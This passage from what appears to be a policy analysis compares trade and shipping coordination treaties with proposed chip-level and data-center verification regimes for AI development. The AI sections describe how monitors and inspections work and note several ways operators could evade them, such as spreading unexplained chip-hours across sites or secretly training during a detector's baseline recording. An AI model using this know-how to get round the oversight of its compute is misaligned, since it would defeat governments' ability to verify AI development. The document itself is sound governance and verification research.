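Other groups needed three votes out of five to link when the gains were high, and four when they were low. Anyone who voted for linkage then had to contribute for the next five rounds. Nearly all of the groups that linked under this rule coordinated. But this rule delayed linkage. Only 40% of the low-gain groups linked at the first vote, although 75% did so by the last. Low-gain groups still earned more on average than those in which one player could force linkage. With high gains, average earnings were similar under the two rules, but the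 worst-performing groups did better under the rule with commitment.

The commitment mattered more than the vote. In the two remaining versions, Barrett and Dannenberg required the same number of votes but let everyone hand in either card afterward. These groups did no better than those in which one player could force linkage. A majority that merely says it favors linkage gives the others little assurance about how its members will act.

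These results are useful for comparing rules but are a poor guide to how often governments would succeed. The students could not talk to one another, and all five had the same payoffs. Governments can negotiate for years, which should make coordination easier, but they also disagree about what they would gain. In the experiment, a failed attempt cost a few cents per round and could not grow into a wider trade war.

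The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2022), also concludes from theory that countries that link unilaterally face, at best, a coordination game in which they cannot rely on reaching the better equilibrium.

Players may not choose the coordination game in the first place. In an earlier experiment, *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) let groups choose between a prisoners' dilemma and a game with a tipping point. The dilemma offered the best possible result, but no equilibrium could sustain it. The tipping game offered a result that players could sustain, although it was sometimes only second-best. Many groups kept choosing the dilemma. Those that eventually switched did better, but they may also have been more perceptive to begin with. Diplomats who hold out for the treaty that would be best if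 everyone obeyed it may be making the same mistake as the groups that stayed with the dilemma.

### The Basel Convention and its exceptions

Researchers often regard environmental clubs as a promising idea that lacks real examples, according to *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements*, a study of treaties with trade provisions. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which took effect in 1992, resembles such a club. It forbids members to export waste to non-members or import waste from them. Nearly every country has joined, but the United States has not. It signed in 1990, and the Senate consented to ratification in 1992, but Congress never passed the laws needed to carry out the treaty.

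The ban puts little pressure on the United States because Article 11 lets members trade waste with non-members under separate agreements, if those agreements protect the environment about as well as the convention does. The United States has agreements with Canada and Mexico, which take most of the hazardous waste it exports, and it trades waste for recycling with other rich countries under OECD rules.

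Exceptions like these reduce b − c, the trade that a country gives up by staying out. Suppose free trade is worth 3 per partner but side agreements preserve 80% of this for outsiders. An outsider then loses only 0.6 per partner, which is below the 0.75 needed for a coordination game among five countries, so joining is no longer worthwhile even when the other four have joined. When the convention's rules on plastic waste became stricter in 2021, the United States made a new arrangement with Canada and still did not join.

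The convention's wide membership is also weak evidence of tipping. Many importing countries already wanted to stop the trade it restricts, because they feared becoming dumping grounds. But restrictions in one country did give others more reason to act. After China banned most imports of plastic waste in 2018, much of the waste went to Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, which soon introduced restrictions too.

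An amendment to the Basel Convention shows how a ratification threshold can cause delay. In 1995 the members agreed to ban exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones. The ban would take effect once three quarters of the members had ratified it, but they disagreed about whether this meant current members or those that had belonged in 1995. In 2011 they settled on the 1995 members, a much smaller group, but the ban still did not take effect until December 2019. The threshold ensured that no country would be bound before enough others had ratified, but it also allowed governments to block the ban by not ratifying it.

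### A carbon price for ships

The most recent test comes from shipping, which causes about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees MARPOL, approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would have added a fuel standard and a price on emissions to MARPOL's annex on air pollution.

The standard would have limited the emissions caused by each unit of energy a ship uses, with two levels of targets that tightened between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed a target would have had to buy "remedial units", at a price that depended on which level it missed. The money would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping.

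Cleaner fuels should get cheaper as more ships use them, but they still cost far more than ordinary fuel. According to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025), ordinary ship fuel cost about $484 per ton in Singapore in September 2025, while sustainable methanol with the same energy content cost about $1,897. Many people in the industry expected a strong carbon price to increase production and bring prices down. But few owners would switch to a fuel that cost about four times as much just because others had, so the framework depended on the penalty to make switching worthwhile.

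The standard would also have been harder to inspect than a ballast tank. Methanol made from natural gas looks the same as methanol made from renewable sources, so inspectors would have to rely on records of where the fuel came from. Governments at a session in spring 2026 were still planning a workshop on how to keep such records, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026).

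### American threats and the vote to adjourn

The April vote was 63 to 16. But BIMCO, an association of shipowners, calls the support "less than impressive" in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), because many countries abstained. The United States had walked out of the talks and did not vote.

The United States then tried to stop the framework from being adopted in October. *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the United States warned of unspecified "reciprocal measures" in April. By October it was considering sanctions, visa restrictions, port fees and limits on access to American ports for countries that supported the framework. Nine diplomats told The San Juan Daily Star that American officials used their strongest language toward smaller or less powerful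 countries. The State Department said that accusations of bullying were false.

On October 17, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Panama had backed the framework in April but voted to adjourn. Japan, Greece and Cyprus had also backed it but abstained. If four of the 57 had voted against the motion, it would have failed.

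In the model, outsiders retaliate only after members impose tariffs on them, but here the United States threatened supporters before the rules existed. A penalty on every member raises the tipping point, as a larger gain from free riding would. In the five-country game with b at 3, a penalty of 3 would move the tipping point from 2.5 to 3, and a penalty above 9 would turn the game into a prisoners' dilemma. With b at 1, a penalty above 1 would be enough. A country that depends heavily on American trade could therefore lose by supporting the framework even if every other country supported it.

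Some of the shift may still have been a failure of coordination. The United States could punish a few countries more easily than 60, so each supporter had more to fear if it expected others to withdraw their support. *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the environmental group Seas At Risk, reports that countries that voted to adjourn or abstained did not necessarily oppose the framework. Some were responding to political or economic pressure, and others were unsure how each vote would affect the procedure.

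This explanation doesn't fit every country. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters would probably sell less fuel if the framework succeeded, so for them universal adoption could be worse than no agreement. Greece has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* reports that the Greek shipowners' union called the framework inappropriate. These governments had reasons to resist even if they were sure everyone else would join. The adjournment seems to have resulted from a mixture of pressure, conflicting interests and doubts about what others would do, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

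A country with a large market can make a coordination treaty much easier to start, but it can also stop one. In the 1970s, the prospect that the United States would impose its own rules on tankers pushed other governments toward a common standard. In 2025, the United States threatened to use access to its ports to oppose a common standard.

### Who has to act for the rules to take effect

The United States also wanted to change how the framework would take effect. gCaptain reports that MARPOL amendments normally enter into force unless a third of the countries, or countries with half of the world's merchant fleet, declare their opposition. The United States proposed requiring explicit acceptance by two thirds of the countries instead. If 100 countries were entitled to decide, 34 could then block the framework by saying nothing, whereas normally they would have to object openly.

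Under the usual procedure, countries that wanted the framework but feared reprisals could let it take effect without drawing attention to themselves. Under explicit acceptance, each would have had to declare its support and wait to see whether enough others did the same. BIMCO notes that explicit acceptance would also have made the start date uncertain, even though the draft set fixed dates from 2028. The meeting nearly voted on the procedure, but the motion to adjourn came first.

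Staying out would have been of limited use to the United States. MARPOL requires equal treatment in port, so an American ship visiting a country that had accepted the framework would have had to meet the same rules as other ships. Exclusion makes a treaty hard to avoid once it is in force, which gives opponents a strong reason to block it beforehand.

### What happened in 2026

For much of 2026 the framework seemed to be recovering. The spring session set up a working group to settle the remaining disputes. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reported that the framework came through negotiations in early September largely intact, despite attempts by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. But the working group's November meeting ended without an agreed text. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This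 Week* (2026), several delegations now argued that MARPOL's air pollution annex could not require payments at all.

Governments met again in London from November 30 to December 4, 2026, but did not hold the postponed vote. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most countries, including China, still backed the framework, but governments approved an outline for a weaker replacement. The replacement would start with a single level of targets, which would split into two levels at an unspecified date. The targets themselves would be decided later. Companies could also comply by investing in cleaner shipping projects and keeping the returns, whereas the original framework would have made them pay into the fund.

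The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the detailed rules that must follow (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that countries may weaken the framework to reach consensus. But Dominguez has a point, because a narrow majority could adopt rules that major shipping countries then refuse to enforce.

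Negotiators will take up the new text in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Until then, shipowners have to guess which fuels the rules will favor. Dominguez said many are ordering ships that can run on either conventional or cleaner fuel. These ships protect owners whichever fuel the rules favor, but owners can keep burning oil in them until cleaner fuel becomes cheaper or a rule makes them switch.

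Some of that pressure already comes from Europe. The European Union charges ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports, and since 2025 it has also limited the greenhouse gas intensity of the fuel they use. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a global rule to replace regional charges so that ships don't pay twice for the same emissions. The European rules could push governments toward a global rule, as American rules for tankers once did, but the United States now opposes one.

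## Chip standards for AI: how they would work and who would gain from wider adoption

MARPOL's ballast rules concern equipment that tankers carry wherever they go. For AI, the closest equivalent is the specialized chips that train and run the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Developers need thousands of these chips, and only a few firms can make them. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. TSMC uses machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the chips that the American company Nvidia designs.

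*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. The calculations a chip performs can also be counted, although the total is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do as developers get more out of each calculation.

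### What a compliant chip would reveal or limit

A compliant chip is an AI chip built to a common standard that either limits where or how the chip is used or lets others check this. No such standard exists yet, but researchers have proposed several features for one. The table combines Ansari's ratings of how ready these features are with what Nvidia already offers.

| Feature | What it reveals or limits | Readiness in late 2026 |
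|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Prototype, with a related Nvidia tool in use |
| Attestation of a chip | Its identity and whether its firmware is genuine | In commercial use |
| Attestation of a training run | What a whole cluster of chips computed | Needs research |
| Renewable licenses | How much a chip can compute before someone renews its permission | Design only |
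| Limits on linking chips | How many chips can work closely together | Concept only |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever rules the parties agree on | Design only |

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which answers with a signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because busy networks also cause delays. Since delays can't show that a chip is in a forbidden place, the owner has to show that it is in a permitted one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that combining measurements from several servers narrows down the area.

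Researchers have built a simple version of location verification on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), citing an earlier study, puts the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Ansari cites the same study but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia could easily afford either. But the method works only once a chip is installed and online, so it cannot detect smuggling during shipment. It is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It also can't identify the chip's user, who may be renting it from another country.

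Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity, location or the software it runs. Nvidia already offers it through a free service called Fleet Intelligence. A program in the data center collects measurements from each chip, and the chip signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia. The program then sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's servers, which compare them with the values a genuine, unaltered chip should produce. These checks run daily or on demand, but only on the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

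A chip that passes this test could still be training any model. Attestation could show that a training run stayed within an agreed limit only if it covered every chip in the cluster and what each one computed. Ansari considers this a research problem, partly because the versions of attestation in the studies Ansari reviewed could not handle jobs spread over several chips.

Renewable licenses would limit use directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip can perform a fixed number of calculations before an outside authority must renew its permission. In one version that Ansari describes, a chip with an expired license runs at 1% of its normal speed. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which stops working without a valid license. At 40,000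 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but nobody has built an AI chip with such licenses.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ calculations on 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The run takes about 116 days. If each chip's license covers 10²¹ calculations, it runs out in under 12 days, so the authority has nine chances to stop the run by refusing renewal. But with 100,000 chips, the developer could finish the whole run on the first set of licenses, so the authority would also need to know how many chips each developer has, or to limit how many can work together.

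One proposal for such a limit would allow fast connections within an approved group of chips but less than 1 gigabyte per second to any chip outside it. Chips in conventional training exchange results every few seconds. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, so at 1 gigabyte per second each exchange would take about 20 seconds, and the chips would spend most of their time waiting. But developers are learning to train with far less communication. Ansari mentions a run called INTELLECT-1, whose chips synchronized only once every 38 minutes, so a 20-second exchange would take up less than 1% of the time. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but it would be risky to build a connection limit into chips that will be in use for years.

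Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research agency ARIA, describes a separate "guarantee processor" that would sit with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure and check the instructions and data going in and out. It could count calculations, record which data a model was trained on, or enforce licenses, and governments could later agree on new rules without replacing the chips. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers both building this into new chips and adding it to existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a strong version would make location verification unnecessary, because the rules would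 apply wherever the chip was.

Owners physically possess their chips, so they could try to tamper with any of these features. Ansari argues that protection can be imperfect as long as evasion costs companies more than compliance and a government that attacks its own chips leaves traces for inspectors to find. Even by this standard, the features that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. That total of roughly six to eight years is still short compared with the time it took to replace the world's tankers.

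### The US Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, mainly to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who needed to approve, did so on December 3. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

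The committee's version gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, and that the text doesn't require them to be unannounced. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill is not to be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The Act specifies what exporters must be able to show but lets the Commerce Department decide how, so it is closer to a performance standard than a technology standard.

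The Act also applies only to chips outside the United States. MARPOL requires the same tanks on American tankers as on everyone else's, but an American data center would not have to prove where its chips are. Exempting American chips may be sensible in a law against smuggling, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty, because other countries would be accepting a check that the United States does not accept for itself.

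The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's later decisions support Foster's account. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that already covered more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips.

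### Does one adopter gain when another adopts?

A chip feature would resemble the ballast tank standard only if it became more attractive to adopt as others adopted it. Wider adoption of location verification would spread the cost of its servers over more chips, but the savings are too small to have this effect. If the servers cost $12.5 million a year, the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, the annual cost per chip is $12.50 for a million chips and $1.25 for ten million. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so saving about $11 per chip would not affect anyone's decision to adopt.

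New hardware has larger fixed costs. Suppose designing and testing a guarantee processor costs $1 billion, and each copy costs another $100. The cost per chip is $1,100 if the industry makes a million compliant chips and $200 if it makes ten million. But the industry would get most of this saving once a manufacturer as large as Nvidia adopted the design for all its chips. After that, adoption by one more small country would barely lower the cost per chip.

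The number of countries matters more if manufacturers prefer not to make two versions of a chip. Suppose it costs $500 million to keep producing a version without the guarantee processor. A manufacturer will do this only while sales of that version cover the cost. As more countries require compliant chips, the remaining market shrinks, and at some point the manufacturer drops the other version even for countries that never adopted the standard. This could create a tipping point for hardware, but one is much less likely for software, which a manufacturer can switch on for some customers and leave off for others. Nvidia plans to do this by requiring neoclouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence while leaving it optional at home.

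Adopters can also share the servers that measure delays. A server in Singapore can check any nearby chip, whoever owns it. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide. Each country that hosts one makes the system slightly better for its neighbors. This is a network effect, but the whole system is cheap enough that a single government or company could pay for it.

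Attestations create the network effect that comes most clearly from the safety feature itself, because they are useful only if somebody accepts them. A cloud company might have customers in ten countries, each of which would otherwise demand its own audit at a cost of $1 million a year. If producing attestations costs the company $4 million a year, they are worthwhile once more than four countries accept them in place of an audit. A government also has more reason to accept attestations when many companies already produce them. Ports and shipowners reinforced each other's choices in a similar way.

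So far, though, companies mainly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool to help get US government approval for chip purchases. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval. The approval would be worth just as much if no other supplier used the tool, and it might be worth more, because competitors without approval would have fewer chips to sell.

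Denying manufacturing equipment and memory to non-adopters can also encourage adoption. ASML alone could stop a chipmaker from producing the most advanced chips, because nobody can make them without its machines. A memory producer's refusal to sell would matter only if the others refused too, so the governments of the countries where they operate would have to coordinate. The United States is trying to arrange this kind of coordination with the MATCH Act, another bill attached to the defense bill. It would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and give partner countries 150 days to align their own rules. But the restriction would give China no reason to adopt a chip standard, because doing so would not restore its access.

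When memory or factory capacity is scarce, wider adoption can leave existing adopters worse off. Each new country that orders compliant chips competes for the same limited supply and pushes up the price. Over several years, larger orders may lead manufacturers to build more factories, but a government deciding this year would see only the higher price.

### Advantages that the leading chips already have

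Nvidia's chips already benefit from a strong network effect unrelated to safety. Developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because so many others use it, and buyers choose Nvidia partly because those programs exist. A safety feature on these chips would spread with them, but this network effect would not make the feature itself more attractive.

Suppose a leading chip is worth 100 to a buyer and a rival chip with less software is worth 60. A safety feature reduces the leading chip's value by 5, because it takes some effort to run and reveals information the buyer would rather keep private.

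| | Before | After more developers join |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chip without the feature | 100 | 110 |
| Leading chip with the feature | 95 | 105 |
| Rival chip | 60 | 60 |

If the manufacturer sells only compliant chips, buyers accept the feature, because 95 is much better than 60. If it sells both versions, they choose the one without it. When more developers arrive, both versions become worth 10 more, so the compliant chip is still worth 5 less. This is like the public goods game at the start, in which a country lost 3 by contributing, no matter how many others did.

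The leading chip's advantage therefore determines how burdensome a safety feature can be before buyers leave. Here the limit is 40 before the new developers join and 50 afterward. This advantage does not create a coordination game among buyers. The key decision belongs to whoever can stop the manufacturer from selling chips without the feature, which for Nvidia is mainly the US government. A standard could spread widely this way without any country needing to expect many others to adopt it, just as American double-hull rules took effect before the rest of the world agreed.

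### China's distrust and its own chips

A safety feature gives a manufacturer little advantage with buyers who see it as a threat. In 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking features and, as Vietnam Star reports, warned of "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities." Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The company argued that such features would give hackers a way in. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software that December, it stressed that installation was optional and that the chips had no tracking hardware.

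At that point, Congress had not passed any tracking requirement, but the proposal alone was enough to raise suspicion. Wording in an American bill seems unlikely to remove that suspicion, because a later Congress could change the law and China would have no say. Nvidia's terms can also change quickly. Less than a year after presenting the software as optional, the company said it would require many foreign customers to use it.

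China may have had another motive. Its government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and concern about backdoors gives it a reason to discourage them from buying foreign ones. Its later behavior suggests that it weighs security against other goals. In January 2026 it allowed three large technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which the Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, describes as an attempt to balance China's need for AI chips against the growth of its own industry. To the extent that China objects in order to protect that industry, a more trustworthy safety feature would not change its position.

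China also has a more basic reason to refuse location verification, since the feature is currently meant to keep advanced chips out of China. The CAIS Action Fund argues that reliable checks would let the United States approve more exports, so fewer countries would turn to Chinese chips. This is plausible for a country such as Malaysia, which wants American chips and could use the checks to show that it isn't passing them on, but China would gain nothing from the arrangement.

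Chinese companies are building a separate supply of AI chips. Huawei designs chips and has its own software platform for them, CANN. Assessments of Chinese companies' progress differ widely. One study that Ansari reviews finds Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key areas, while another describes Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei also obtained more than 2 million chips from Taiwan's TSMC through front companies. By late 2026 Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though Faisal reports that it still earned $2.4 billion there in one quarter from less advanced chips.

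A safety feature that only one side trusts could help a separate chip supply develop its own network effect, which could make a later, better version of the feature harder to sell. In the earlier example, the leading chip is worth 100 and the rival is worth 60. If the Chinese government puts the risk from an American-controlled feature at 50, the compliant chip is worth only 50 to Chinese buyers, so they choose the rival. As developers write more software for the rival chip, its value rises to 75. If the United States later redesigns the feature and the perceived risk falls to 30, the compliant chip is worth 70, which is more than the rival was worth at the beginning but less than it is worth now.

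Ansari describes a similar timing problem. The features a treaty would need may take most of a decade to develop and install, but governments can impose them only while a few suppliers control advanced chip manufacturing. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival country's own innovation. If this is right, attempts to use the chip industry's concentration could also end it sooner.

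### A standard that each side can inspect

One reply to China's distrust is that the problem is secret designs under one country's control, which an open standard could avoid. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on open-source designs, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, which anyone can examine. They also propose that licenses could require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments, so that no single government could shut down everyone else's chips.

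A treaty could apply such a standard equally to every member. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines an agreement under which each state ensures that the advanced AI chips on its territory have certain design features, including a unique identifier, and reports their locations to an international body. Such a treaty would resemble MARPOL much more than the Chip Security Act does, because it would cover chips in American data centers as well as Chinese ones.

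An open design solves only part of the problem, because the factory may not have followed it. An inspector can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, but not whether one of the billions of transistors on a chip is out of place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that before outsiders could trust a chip, they would have to investigate how it was designed, manufactured and given its secret keys.

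Governments could take random samples of chips and examine them in a laboratory, which would destroy them. If 1% of the chips in a shipment had been altered, a sample of 300 would contain at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If the manufacturer had altered every chip, a sample of one would be enough. Recognizing an alteration is harder than finding an altered chip, especially if the alteration is small and well hidden. In addition, only the guarantee processor would be open. The rest of the AI chip would probably remain a trade secret, and a suspicious government would worry about that part as well.

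Shared control over licenses creates problems. If five governments must all approve each renewal, any one of them can halt the others' chips by refusing, and if only three must approve, the other two can be outvoted. The United States might object to this even more strongly than China, because American companies have more advanced chips to lose. A standard that only required chips to report information would be easier to accept, because other governments could not use it to switch off the computers in a hospital or a military research center.

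Another option is to leave the chips unchanged and put the checks in separate equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of building checks into chips, and considers instead using external devices that both sides have examined. Such a device could be much simpler than an AI chip, so each side would be more likely to understand all of it. It could also monitor both Chinese and American chips, which matters more as China makes more of its own. But someone would have to visit the data center to check that the device was connected to the right machines.

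## Data-center standards: inspection, mutual recognition and access to customers

A standard for data centers would cover the power supply, network connections and the operator's records, and could apply to existing buildings. It could spread as the tanker standard did if operators lost enough by staying outside it.

### What the standard could require

Operators would first have to register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and businesses. A government could set the registration threshold in megawatts. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 10,000 chips draw 15 megawatts. The European Commission has proposed that data centers disclose their energy and water efficiency, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules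 for data centers*. Energy figures help governments find large facilities, but they don't show what the chips compute.

The threshold should apply to the total number of chips an owner has, because developers can train one model across several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this will soon be only slightly less efficient than training at a single site. An owner with ten sites of 9,000 chips each would fall below a threshold of 10,000 per site while controlling 90,000 chips.

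Operators would also install power meters and network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data center's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to the cost of the facility, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Delay could cost far more. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that getting power quickly matters more to the return on a data center than energy prices or tax incentives. If chips worth $5 billion lose their value evenly over five years, each month of waiting for an inspector costs about $83 million. A workable standard would let data centers open on schedule and be inspected afterward.

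For large training runs, the operator would keep a training plan, which lists the data, algorithms and settings in advance, and a training transcript, which records how the model developed. Anyone with a complete plan and enough chips could roughly reproduce the model, so these records need strong protection. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. A standard could require higher levels for more capable models. Harack and colleagues also advise governments not to put AI facilities next to secret military equipment, since that would make it harder to let inspectors in.

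### One inspection from declaration to finding

Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, which takes about 28 million chip-hours on the chips in the earlier licensing example. An operator has 10,000 of these chips.

The cycle begins when the operator declares which chips it owns and what they computed over the past month. To protect its secrets, the operator hands over hashes instead of the data. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the operator later reveals the file in a secure place, inspectors can confirm that it is the one the operator declared.

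Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments could start this immediately. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a demanding precedent from arms control, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight AI treaty proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include monitoring devices outside the chips.

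Next, the inspectors check how the chips' time was used. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work adds up to 7 million, the unexplained 200,000 are less than 1% of what the prohibited run would need. But a hundred data centers with the same gap would together have 20 million unexplained chip-hours a month, enough to finish the run in about six weeks. Inspectors therefore must add up the gaps across sites and use power readings to check whether the chips were idle.

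Inspectors also have to check that the chips did the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving the data center. Inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator must produce the original data. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, regardless of the total traffic. If only 0.01% are false, inspectors would need a sample of about 32,000 for the same chance. The gateway makes it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it doesn't prevent the training, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

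The originals go to a neutral data center, perhaps in a third country, that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor. Computers there rerun parts of the declared work, test the model and report only whether it complies. Harack and colleagues suggest that countries could eventually do some of their AI development in such places too. A country that quit the agreement would then risk losing the chips it had put there.

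A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends starting with a request for clarification and escalating gradually to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause of the chips. As a last resort, human assessors could study the disputed records inside the neutral facility and answer only yes or no to each question. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to accept years of restrictions on where they work.

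If inspectors find a violation, someone still has to decide whether to blame the cloud provider or its customer. One solution is to require providers and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, so that failing to report one counts against them.

None of this finds a data center that the owner never declared. Governments need chip sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for that. A cheater will choose the method least likely to be caught, so if inspectors catch 95% of violations at declared sites but governments find only 30% of hidden sites, the system deters cheating about as well as one that catches 30% of all violations.

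### What engineers have built and tested

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested one part of this cycle with a sensor that measures the electric current drawn by a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. Kimpson fitted a detection program to recordings of permitted work only, then tried five ways of disguising prohibited training. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings that contained training. When training alternated with permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

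It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the readings. A more serious weakness is that an operator can make the program treat training as normal by secretly training a model during the initial recording. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording, so they would still need physical access.

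Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes progress on cryptographic proofs that a response came from a particular model. The company suggests these proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. A year earlier, Harack and colleagues had considered such proofs impractical at scale. The proofs cover the use of a finished model, which is easier to check than training. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) explains that a treaty could pause all training and have inspectors confirm that chips run only permitted models, but warns against relying mainly on this approach. Verifying training, though harder, would let some of it continue.

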